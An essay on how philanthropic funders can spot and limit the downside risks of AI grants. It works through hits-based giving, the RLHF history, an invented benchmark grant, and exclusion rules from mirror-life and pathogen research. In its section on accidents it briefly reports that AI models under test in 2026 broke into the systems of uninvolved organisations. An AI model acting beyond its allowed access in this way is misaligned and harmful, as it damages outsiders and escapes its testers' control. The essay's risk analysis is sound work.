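# How philanthropic funders can check risky AI grants before and after they make them

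## Why ordinary checks are not enough for risky technology

Philanthropic funders are foundations, charitable funds and individual donors who give money for a public purpose. Some pay for work on artificial intelligence (AI), such as safety research, tests of what AI systems can do, and training for people who want to enter the field. A few have also put money into companies that build AI systems. Funders check recipients before paying them, and usually while the work goes on, and call these checks due diligence.

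Most due diligence checks whether the recipient will spend the money as promised, but not what will happen if it does. For a food bank that is usually enough, because a food bank that does what it promised has fed people. But an AI research group can be honest, solvent and good at its job, deliver exactly the method it proposed, and still leave the world more dangerous because somebody else misuses that method. For example, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for proposals from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, notes that the skills that let a model find and patch weak points in a defender's software also help an attacker break into systems that nobody has patched yet.

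The downstream effects of a grant are whatever follows from it beyond the work it directly pays for, including what other people do with the results. Downside risk is the chance that a grant leaves the world worse off than no grant would have. It doesn't cover grants that waste money by achieving nothing, which is a milder failure. Assessing downside risk means comparing the grant with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it, including whether someone else would have supplied the money. A funder often cannot tell whether a grant's total effect is good or bad, which is called sign uncertainty.

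One case from the field's early history has all of these features. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the danger that AI might wipe out humanity, played a part in DeepMind's founding years. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced its lead donor, the investor Peter Thiel, to two of DeepMind's founders. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which was also the first company with the stated mission of building AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. An audit of the institute's accounts would not have identified this as a risk. It is still debatable whether the introduction did more good or harm. DeepMind might have found another investor within months anyway. The introduction may have brought dangerous systems closer, or it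 may have put people who had heard the warnings at the head of a leading laboratory.

### What ordinary due diligence covers

Ordinary due diligence covers legal status, finances, honesty and competence. The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026), an April memo to the people it funds, explains well how a large foundation does this. The foundation checks grants because they must serve charitable purposes and comply with the law. Staff often start gathering information before the foundation has decided on a grant, and they continue until the grant ends. They search public sources, sometimes with AI tools whose findings they then verify. They also talk to the applicant and send written yes-or-no questions. They examine riskier grants more closely. If they find a problem, they may add reporting duties, attach conditions to payments, withhold money until the applicant fixes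 the problem, restructure the grant, or pay for legal or financial help.

An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, by the founder of the funder Open Road Alliance and the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, gives more detail on the checklist items. Their reviewer reads the applicant's budget in the applicant's own format, checks the balance sheet for assets the applicant is free to spend, and asks for a twelve-month cash flow forecast. Open Road scores its recoverable grants on roughly 30 factors, including liquidity, management quality and country risk, and uses the score to decide how closely to monitor each recipient. Recipients in the lowest-risk group have a half-hour phone call once a quarter, while those in the highest may have to send monthly accounts and host a quarterly visit.

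The same article sorts a funder's risks into four kinds. Financial risk is losing money, reputational risk is embarrassment, and governance risk covers legal, tax and management failings such as conflicts of interest. Impact risk covers events that damage a project's *intended* impact, but not harm to outsiders. Under this definition, a project that does what it set out to do has no impact problem, whatever anyone later does with the results.

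Open Road surveyed 200 randomly selected donors in 2015, and 76 percent said they did not even ask applicants about possible risks to the project. Yet both funders and recipients estimated that an unexpected obstacle would derail one project in five.

The MacArthur memo describes the ordinary approach: "Our goal is not to find reasons not to make a grant." This is a decent and sensible attitude towards an applicant with untidy accounts, since conditions and a good bookkeeper can put accounts in order. It is a poor fit when the funder worries that the project's success would cause harm, because a quarterly report cannot undo the publication of a dangerous method. Funders of AI work still need the ordinary checks, since a group that cannot look after its money probably cannot look after a dangerous result either, but they also need to be willing to find a reason to say no.

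### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its approach to risk goes back to a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy in which Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, argued for hits-based giving. This means accepting that most grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. He was open to supporting work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

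Karnofsky's illustration compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected value of the second is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented,

so a funder who cares about expected value should be indifferent between them. And if the long shot could prevent 6,000 deaths, the funder should take the long shot.

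The model is venture capital, in which investors buy shares in young companies. Most of the companies fail, but a handful return so much that they pay for the rest. Karnofsky cited Paul Graham's essay on start-up investing as a parallel. He used the comparison again in a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), where he described making ten bets and being content if most had no impact. He also pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He argued that philanthropists are well placed to make such bets because they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public.

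If a few hits account for most of the good, any rule that would have screened them out is a bad one. So Karnofsky dropped several rules that other funders follow. He would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since the best-informed advisers in a small field are often friends of the applicants. He kept some protections, such as telling decision-makers about personal connections and looking hard for the best counterarguments. This approach was probably right for AI safety in 2016, because a funder who waited for expert consensus would have funded very little of it.

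### Where the comparison with venture capital fails

Someone who buys $1 million of shares can lose at most $1 million, but there is no limit on how much they can gain. The strategy of backing many risky companies depends on that limit on losses. If an investor puts the same amount into ten companies and nine become worthless, a tenth that returns twenty times its stake easily covers the losses.

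Karnofsky's example has a floor as well. The failed grant prevents no deaths, and it causes none. Readers took the idea the same way: *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a forum post proposing to test the approach, paraphrased it as a framework in which 90 percent of grants have zero impact. But nothing guarantees that a failed grant stops at zero. Take the same long shot and split up the 90 percent, with invented numbers. Say there is an 80 percent chance that nothing happens and a 10 percent chance that the work causes 5,000 deaths. Now the expected value is

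0.1 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 0,

and if the bad outcome is 10,000 deaths, the grant is worth minus 500. In the formula, the size of the harm has no connection to the size of the cheque. A small grant that helps someone publish a dangerous technique can do more damage than a large one that pays for a dull conference.

Start-ups can hurt people too. A venture investor's losses are limited to the stake only because the investor does not count harm to other people. A philanthropist who sets out to do good for the world has to count that harm, because the people harmed are part of the world.

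Spreading money across more grants gives a philanthropist more chances to fund a big success, but also more chances to fund a disaster. A venture fund also gets more chances at success by making more investments, but it can lose only the money it put into the ones that fail. If each of 100 grants carries an independent 1 percent chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

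Karnofsky did see the problem. One of his working principles is to ask how much damage a misguided project could do in the worst plausible case, and to use the answer to decide how cautiously to proceed and how much effort to put into counterarguments. That is the right question, but it does not appear in the arithmetic, and it has to compete with a method built to find large effects. Karnofsky noted that he had picked his historical examples for the size of their impact, rather than for whether the impact was positive. A method that is good at finding large effects will also find large harmful ones, unless another part of the process checks whether the effects are good or bad.

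Investors also learn from their mistakes faster than philanthropic funders do, because they see when a company fails or its shares fall and can adjust. A philanthropic funder could make the same error for a decade without noticing. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms that worry AI safety funders lie in the future and can't be studied yet, which limits useful feedback on what works.

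Funders should match their scrutiny to a grant's worst case, so that a grant to translate a textbook goes through quickly while one to build powerful systems takes longer. Refusing every grant with a bad worst case would be a mistake, because no applicant can prove that its work is harmless, and turning down good safety research can also leave the world worse off.

### Who receives the money, and in what form

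The worst case depends a good deal on the applicant. A grant to a frontier developer, an organisation that builds the most capable AI systems, may give the funder some influence over its safety practices, but it may also pay for capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more. The best-known example is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in 2017. A safety research group, such as Redwood Research, studies how to keep AI systems under control. The risks of funding one are less direct. A technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product.

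Makers of tests and benchmarks, such as Epoch AI, measure what AI systems can do. The public needs those measurements, but developers can also use the tests as targets. Academic laboratories usually publish openly and train students, and a funder has little control over who reads the papers or where the students go to work.

A funder cannot rely on an organisation's name to tell which kind of recipient it is dealing with. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Its name suggests a safety organisation, but it is trying to build an AI system far more capable than any human.

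The form of the money matters too, because it determines what the funder can control:

- **General support** is money the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry records $150,000 of it in 2026 for dialogues between leading scientists on AI risk.
- **A project grant** pays for specified work. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The restriction is weaker than it looks, since a recipient that would have done the project anyway can move its own money elsewhere.
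- **An equity investment** buys a share of a company, so the funder gains if the company does well. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, joined a $124 million funding round for the AI developer Anthropic in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

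Grant recipients often have several funders. The research group FAR.AI, for example, drew its 2025 commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). With this many funders, each may assume that another has considered the risks.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Individual grants have also grown. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment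 research organisation, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It is also approving grants faster.

Figures for other funders are less certain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field, warns that its numbers are often best guesses from public information and that it may count some money twice. The August 2026 edition put Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, at $60 million in 2025 and about $350 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is double the growth in Longview's published total over half a year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, went from nothing in 2025 to an estimated $250 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, stayed near $30 million.

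More funding may be coming. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This modelled figure covers giving to all causes, and AI safety would get only part of it. Anthropic has since listed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledges of its seven co-founders at $112 billion at the listing price, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

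So many new donors may soon be making these decisions, and many of them will owe their money to the companies whose progress their grants could speed up or slow down. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of two established donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also depends on AI. This doesn't make their judgement wrong, but it does make it a bad idea to rely on any one donor's sense that a grant is probably fine.

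A funder that wants to do better works roughly in this order. It looks for ways a grant could do harm, decides in advance what it will not fund, and estimates what its money would change. Then it has the proposal reviewed, sets the terms of the grant, and follows up once the money has gone out.

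## Finding the ways a grant could do harm

To find the ways a grant could do harm, a funder should begin by assuming that the work succeeds and the team publishes it, then ask who else could use it and what they would do with it. Applicants seldom volunteer an answer, because they write proposals to win money.

A general worry, such as "criminals might like this too", is hard to act on or check. The funder can make it useful by writing it down as a route, a sequence of events that leads from the grant to a particular harm. For each route, the funder should record every step that must happen for the harm to occur, who would have to act, and the first visible sign that the sequence is under way.

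Suppose an applicant wants to build an AI tool that finds security flaws in software. One route to harm has four steps: the tool works, outsiders get hold of it, a criminal group adapts it, and the group attacks before software owners have repaired the flaws. The applicant's team decides who receives the tool, but the last two steps depend on what the criminals do and how slowly the owners make repairs. An early sign would be an adapted copy on a code-sharing site, which might appear weeks before an attack.

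Writing out the steps shows where a funder could break the chain. Say, with invented numbers, that the four steps have chances of 90, 80, 50 and 30 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108,

or about 11 percent. If the team gives the tool only to software owners, and this cuts the chance of outsiders getting it from 80 to 10 percent, the total falls to about 1.4 percent. These are guesses, and multiplying guesses doesn't turn them into facts. But the sum does show that a single condition on the grant could remove most of the risk from this route.

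No funder can fully investigate every way a grant could do harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises companies to set thresholds for how severe and how likely a risk must be before it triggers deeper checks. The same idea works for grants, provided that a very severe harm can trigger the checks even when it looks unlikely. Scenarios are easier to argue with than scores, so a Ford Foundation framework for vetting technology proposals is a good model for writing up the risks. It pairs each warning sign with questions that help a reviewer spot it and with an invented scenario of how it could lead to harm in a particular setting.

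### Six routes to harm

A grant for safety research can do harm by **speeding up AI capabilities**. Developers adopt a method from the research, their products sell better, and investors pay for larger systems. Those systems then arrive sooner, which is harmful if the world is not ready for them. This can happen without bad intentions, through developers and investors doing their ordinary jobs. The first sign is usually that a developer's engineers adopt the method or ask the research team for help with it.

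**People outside the project may misuse the methods or tools it publishes.** A paper on how to break a model's safeguards helps developers repair them, but readers can also use it to break the safeguards of models that nobody will repair. Publication is the step to examine most closely because the team cannot undo it. Early signs of misuse include copies of the code with the safety limits removed and questions from anonymous users about tasks the tool was never meant for.

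A grant can also give a developer **legitimacy and recruits**. A respected funder's name may reassure people who would otherwise have avoided the company, and a training programme for safety researchers may supply it with staff. The harm depends on what those people do there, such as whether someone who joins to test models for dangerous behaviour ends up training them instead. A funder can check whether its name appears in recruitment material and track which jobs its trainees take.

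**Safety-washing** is work that makes a dangerous product look safe, and it can happen even when the researchers are honest. They may test a model for one kind of danger, find little, and report this with suitable caveats. The developer then quotes the result at the product's launch without the caveats, and customers or officials conclude that somebody has checked the whole product. The first sign is that quotation, which is easy to find because the developer wants people to see it.

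**Staff or data moving elsewhere.** People trained at a charity's expense may take their skills elsewhere, as when former staff of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Test questions, records of experts at work and unpublished results can all have commercial value, and the university or charity that holds them may be free to sell them. The early sign is a resignation or an enquiry about licensing.

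**Accidents during the work** can cause harm even if nothing is published and no outsider is involved. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train models to misbehave, or give them tools and internet access to see what they will do. In 2026, models being tested at leading developers broke into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. In some cases, the developer had set up the test incorrectly. The first sign of such an accident would be an unexplained network connection in the test records, but nobody will notice it unless they read the records.

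### What happened with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-documented case of safety research that became part of a commercial product. It trains an AI system towards goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compare the system's outputs and choose the better ones. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original system until its outputs score highly with the reward model.

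Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. He wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge, and he thought researchers had to get the simple version working first. Christiano (2023) gave a history of the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The first project succeeded in 2017. A larger team led by Geoffrey Irving began applying the method to language models in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and a follow-up paper refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then started putting it into production, and Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with RLHF, in November 2022. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

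Christiano still thought the work had been worth doing. It let researchers see how the method fails on real systems, and more ambitious methods build on it, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He guessed, wildly by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF once they needed it. He added that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they found out.

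The sharpest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted the essay. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable, but said he could probably accept it once he learned that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building very powerful systems, and partly because ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

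Their main disagreement was over how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. Christiano mostly credited the chat format and easy access. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's February 2023 chatbot, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

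Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently also makes a difference, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. I think his logic is right, but someone still has to do that weighing, and Christiano was assessing his own work.

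Christiano and Habryka were both guessing, and wrote within about three months of ChatGPT's launch. They agreed that the work on RLHF had sped up AI but disagreed about whether it had done so by days, weeks or months. Other developers have since adopted RLHF widely, which supports Habryka's view that it was commercially important but also fits Christiano's view that somebody would have developed it anyway.

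The work on RLHF could also do harm in ways other than speeding up capabilities. Christiano himself thought the stronger argument against it was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all, which is a case of supplying a developer with recruits. Staff also took the method elsewhere. By Habryka's account, the only other capabilities-focused developer with its own RLHF system by then was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. RLHF could also make a product look safer than it was, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and may leave behaviour that only looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study the problems in those models.

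In 2017, a funder writing down how a grant could do harm by speeding up AI capabilities could have listed people at OpenAI preparing the method for products as a useful first sign. That happened nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, and it would have been a good time to ask whether the next grant for this kind of research should go to a different problem.

### A benchmark for AI research agents

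Funders often meet the same difficulty with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out open-ended tasks. It wanted to know how close agents were to doing important real work, including AI research. By July 2024 it had made $25 million in grants.

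Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that such benchmarks might do harm by accelerating "extremely powerful and dangerous AI". It judged this risk real but smaller than the benefit of helping experts agree on what agents could do and giving governments some warning. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, expected the benchmarks to make very powerful AI arrive sooner, and she surveyed people in the field before going ahead. The call excluded proposals mainly aimed at building better agents, but allowed some incidental improvement because a team has to build a reasonably good agent to get a first set of scores.

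That distinction was hard to apply to grant recipients. A 2024 forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, pointed out that at least two of the grants went to professors who also develop agents. Karthik Narasimhan's project at Princeton received $1,045,620. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* records the other grant, $547,452 for research led by Graham Neubig, who had also co-founded a company building an open-source software agent. One commenter agreed that a grant could subsidise a recipient's harmful work, but noted that it could also draw their attention away from it, and that a funder can tell fairly easily whether a benchmark is any good.

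Now take an invented grant. A university laboratory asks for $2 million over two years to build a benchmark of AI agents' research ability. The amount is ordinary for the field: the successor call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. The laboratory will pay experienced researchers to write 60 tasks, such as finding out why a training run failed or making a small model learn faster from the same data. It will record how people solve them, build a simple agent to obtain the first scores, and publish everything. A first attempt at the funder's list might look like this:

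| Route | Steps that must hold | Who would have to act | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster capabilities | Developers train agents on the tasks or close copies; the gains carry over to real AI research | Developers' training teams | A developer asks for more tasks, or scores jump soon after release |
| Misuse of methods or tools | The laboratory publishes its agent; someone adapts it to research on malicious software | Strangers with enough computing power | Altered copies of the agent appear online |
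| Legitimacy and recruits | A developer becomes a named partner; students on the project come to see it as the natural next employer | The developer's recruiters, and the students | The developer offers internships or free computing |
| Safety-washing | Agents score badly because the first agent is weak; a developer cites the low scores as a reason to skip precautions | The developer's policy staff, and officials who believe them | A safety report quotes the score without the caveats |
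| Staff or data carried elsewhere | The recordings of experts turn out to be good training material; a company buys them or hires the people who made them | Team members, or the university's licensing office | An enquiry about a licence, or a key resignation |
| Accidents during the work | An agent has internet access; it acts outside its task; nobody stops it | The team, by leaving access open | An unexpected connection or computing bill |

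Faster capabilities and safety-washing deserve most of the funder's time here, and reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other. Open Philanthropy's call favoured benchmark tasks that resemble real work, that matter if an agent can do them, and that give a smooth scale of scores, for example through partial credit. All three features make a benchmark better for warning people, but also better for training, since a developer wants realistic tasks on which each small improvement earns a higher score. A cruder benchmark would be less useful to developers, but more likely to produce a misleadingly low score that someone can use for safety-washing.

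According to the same reply to the forum post, a new benchmark adds little to developers' progress, because those who want a target can usually find another of similar quality, but it may add a lot to public understanding. The writer also thought that the danger might grow as AI came closer to having major effects. The claim that a new benchmark adds little to progress is harder to defend for a benchmark of AI research ability, because training on it would improve a skill that speeds up the development of all the others.

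The funder could ask the laboratory to keep most of the tasks and all the recordings private, publish the scores with a plain statement of what a low score doesn't show, and run the agents without access to the open internet. Outsiders can't check private tasks as easily, so the laboratory might let a few independent researchers inspect them. With those changes the grant looks reasonable. If the laboratory insists on publishing the recordings, the funder should probably say no, since that would give developers the project's most useful training material and add fairly little to public knowledge.

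### What the published checklists cover

Several organisations publish checklists for funders who receive AI proposals, and these are in clear demand. Project Evident, an American non-profit that advises on the use of data, studied funders who had paid for AI projects. *The AI Wave is Here* (Di Troia, 2025) reports that only 36 percent of the programme officers surveyed felt confident judging whether an AI project was technically feasible, and 50 percent felt confident judging its ethical effects. Data safety was their leading ethical concern, and they agreed little about the others.

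Project Evident built its checklist from questions that six funders already used. According to Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* (2025), those funders asked why the applicant had chosen AI for the problem, how the people affected had taken part, what data the tool would collect and who would own the finished product. They also asked about privacy, security and plans to reduce negative effects. The accompanying report and toolkit, Schusterman Family Philanthropies' *Funding the Future*, is for "AI implementation requests", meaning proposals to use AI, for example in a school or a charity's helpline.

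The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which specialises in technology, wrote its guide for a similar reader. It drew the guide from common themes in hundreds of proposals, and its *Strategy Definition* describes the principles as "not intended to be exhaustive". The foundation also runs a training module in which funders practise on two invented proposals. In one, a non-profit builds its own AI tool for the public, and in the other it adopts a ready-made tool for its office. Neither proposal is for research whose results other people could put to a different use.

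*Signals of Readiness* (Farley and Forster, 2025) concentrates on training data, bias and user feedback. It does include one good counterfactual question, which is whether the AI system is fairer than the human decisions it replaces. Even the academic criticism has a related focus, on projects that fail the people they are for. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) examined 35 funding documents covering about $410 million and found that some put technology first despite their stated social aims.

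The invented benchmark would do well on most of these questions. The laboratory knows where its data comes from, can explain why it is studying AI, and has experts to check the tasks. Project Evident's question about ownership might lead a reviewer to the recordings, and its question about negative effects could uncover any kind of harm if the reviewer already knows what to look for. But a reviewer who doesn't could finish the list without asking whether developers will train on the benchmark.

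Fast Forward's *AI Proposal Assessment Tool* comes closest to covering harm from success. Fast Forward, which supports technology non-profits, supplies written prompts that a reviewer gives to an AI assistant along with the proposal, and the assistant drafts questions for the applicant. One prompt is headed "Is the downside bigger than the upside?" Another covers who else might be affected and "what the technology could enable beyond its intended use". That wording would cover misuse and, read broadly, faster progress in AI capabilities. However, both prompts test whether the applicant is aware of the problem, and an applicant who is aware of a danger can still misjudge its size.

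Some funders would resist going further. An interviewee from the Ballmer Group, quoted by Future of Good, said that it was not the funder's role to mitigate every possible scenario, and that funders should trust non-profits to do that work. This is sensible for a homework tool, because the non-profit sees the pupils every week and can correct mistakes. It works less well for published research, where the people who cause the harm may never have spoken to the applicant. For research proposals, a funder can add to its checklist a request that applicants name the outsiders most likely to use the result, describe what they would do with it, and explain how the team would find out.

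## Deciding in advance what not to fund

A funder that has found a way that its grants might lead to harm can judge each proposal as it arrives, or it can adopt an exclusion rule, announcing that it will not fund a certain class of work, whoever applies.

Funders with exclusion rules are harder to persuade to support a dangerous project. The applicant may be brilliant and sincere, and a programme officer who has spent three months on the proposal usually wants to say yes. Researchers can also see from the rules which work won't be funded, so a doctoral student doesn't spend four years preparing for it. If several funders keep to the same rule, they avoid the unilateralist's curse, in which a project goes ahead because the most optimistic funder supports it, even if the others would not.

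The drawback is that funders applying a rule can't weigh the details of each project, so they refuse some good ones. The rule also needs a boundary that people can apply without a long argument, and other funders have to respect it, or applicants will go to them instead. Funders in biology and climate research have tried rules of very different strictness.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some laboratories had begun early work towards it.

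In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against going further towards making mirror bacteria. They argued that these bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences depend on the handedness of a microbe's molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away.

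They recommended banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders to make clear that they would not support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell, both of which come late in the process. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for other purposes. Such molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

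Funders had supported both research into the dangers of mirror life and efforts to create it. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into the danger, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, on biosecurity issues that included mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in the same year the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

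By February 2026 several US funders had publicly changed course. Some said they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, including Renaissance Philanthropy, which published its refusal in November 2025. Others said that the synthetic biology they pay for should avoid enabling it. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy with a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms in the research it will not fund (United States Government, 2026). In the UK, the *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* from UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, lists work towards mirror life as an example of risky research that needs safeguards, but does not exclude it.

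Each funder mostly checks its own grants. Some coordinate through the *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Signatories promise to review a project's biosecurity before funding it and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes using the compact to restrict funding for high-risk mirror biology.

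These refusals have not clearly stopped anything yet. Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, had been trying to build a mirror cell herself. Common Dreams, citing the Guardian, reports that she changed direction the year before the warning, after studying the risks. Ireland found that the earlier projects had shrunk or ended, and that the scientists behind the warning did not believe anyone was now trying to make mirror bacteria. So the funders have mostly confirmed a decision that the researchers had already made. The refusals could still matter later, because building a mirror organism would take a lot of money and a newcomer would have to raise it.

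One objection is that scientists have raised such alarms before. *Mirror Life*, an online article, recounts the argument that recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells all led to calls for bans, then brought benefits without the predicted disasters. The evidence is also incomplete. Ireland notes that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria could evade the immune system.

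Adamala and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about past false alarms, which would be stronger if the ban gave up more than it does. Chemists can make mirror molecules by other means, so medicine does not need the organism, and nobody could recall it once it had spread. Adamala and colleagues would also drop the ban if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe.

Even this boundary is unclear in places. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful for manufacturing mirror molecules but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. By contrast, he thought refusing research that directly aims at mirror life was "a simple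 ask".

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Funders of research on ordinary pathogens cannot separate dangerous work from useful work so easily. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily may show which natural strains to watch, but it may also create the strain people feared. British funders have responded by judging each project individually, while the US government has tried to write a ban.

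The British approach goes back to a joint position of two public research councils, BBSRC and MRC, and the Wellcome Trust, a large health foundation. Their *Managing risks of research misuse* describes five changes to how they handled grants. They put a question about misuse on the application form, told peer reviewers to consider the issue, gave funding committees a procedure for cases that raised concern, added misuse to their guidelines on good research practice, and required grant holders to report new risks. They did not exclude any class of work. They preferred to rely mainly on scientists to govern themselves, and argued that fighting disease requires responsible research on harmful organisms.

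The two councils later revised the statement. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* announced a new application question for early 2026, covering the tools and outputs of the research and "scenarios beyond intended applications". The current statement, updated in June 2026, applies to everything UKRI funds that touches biology or medicine. Applicants must weigh the benefits against the risks and first consider safer ways to answer the same question. For example, a virologist can study how a virus enters cells by using a version that can multiply only in the laboratory. UKRI may seek further expert advice, require a formal risk assessment before work starts, or attach conditions to the award.

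This relies on applicants to report the dangers of their own work, even though they want the money. The original three funders acknowledged that their changes would not stop somebody who meant to do harm and would not identify risks that emerged later. UKRI tries to encourage honesty by promising that "declaring potential misuse risks will not prejudice funding decisions", as long as the applicant has suitable safeguards. An exclusion rule discourages honesty, because applicants who admit that their project falls under the rule lose the grant.

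The American rules have had a less orderly history. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. The government published one in late July 2026, dated 20 July.

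The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it meets both parts of a test:

- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one.
- It could have significant negative consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

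A project that only *might* lead to one of the outcomes goes to an independent review body, which has to confirm that it doesn't meet the definition. How a project is treated therefore depends on whether its risk is "substantial" or merely possible. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh the benefit of developing medical countermeasures against the possible harm when deciding what the ban covers, which makes the policy closer to case-by-case review than its title suggests.

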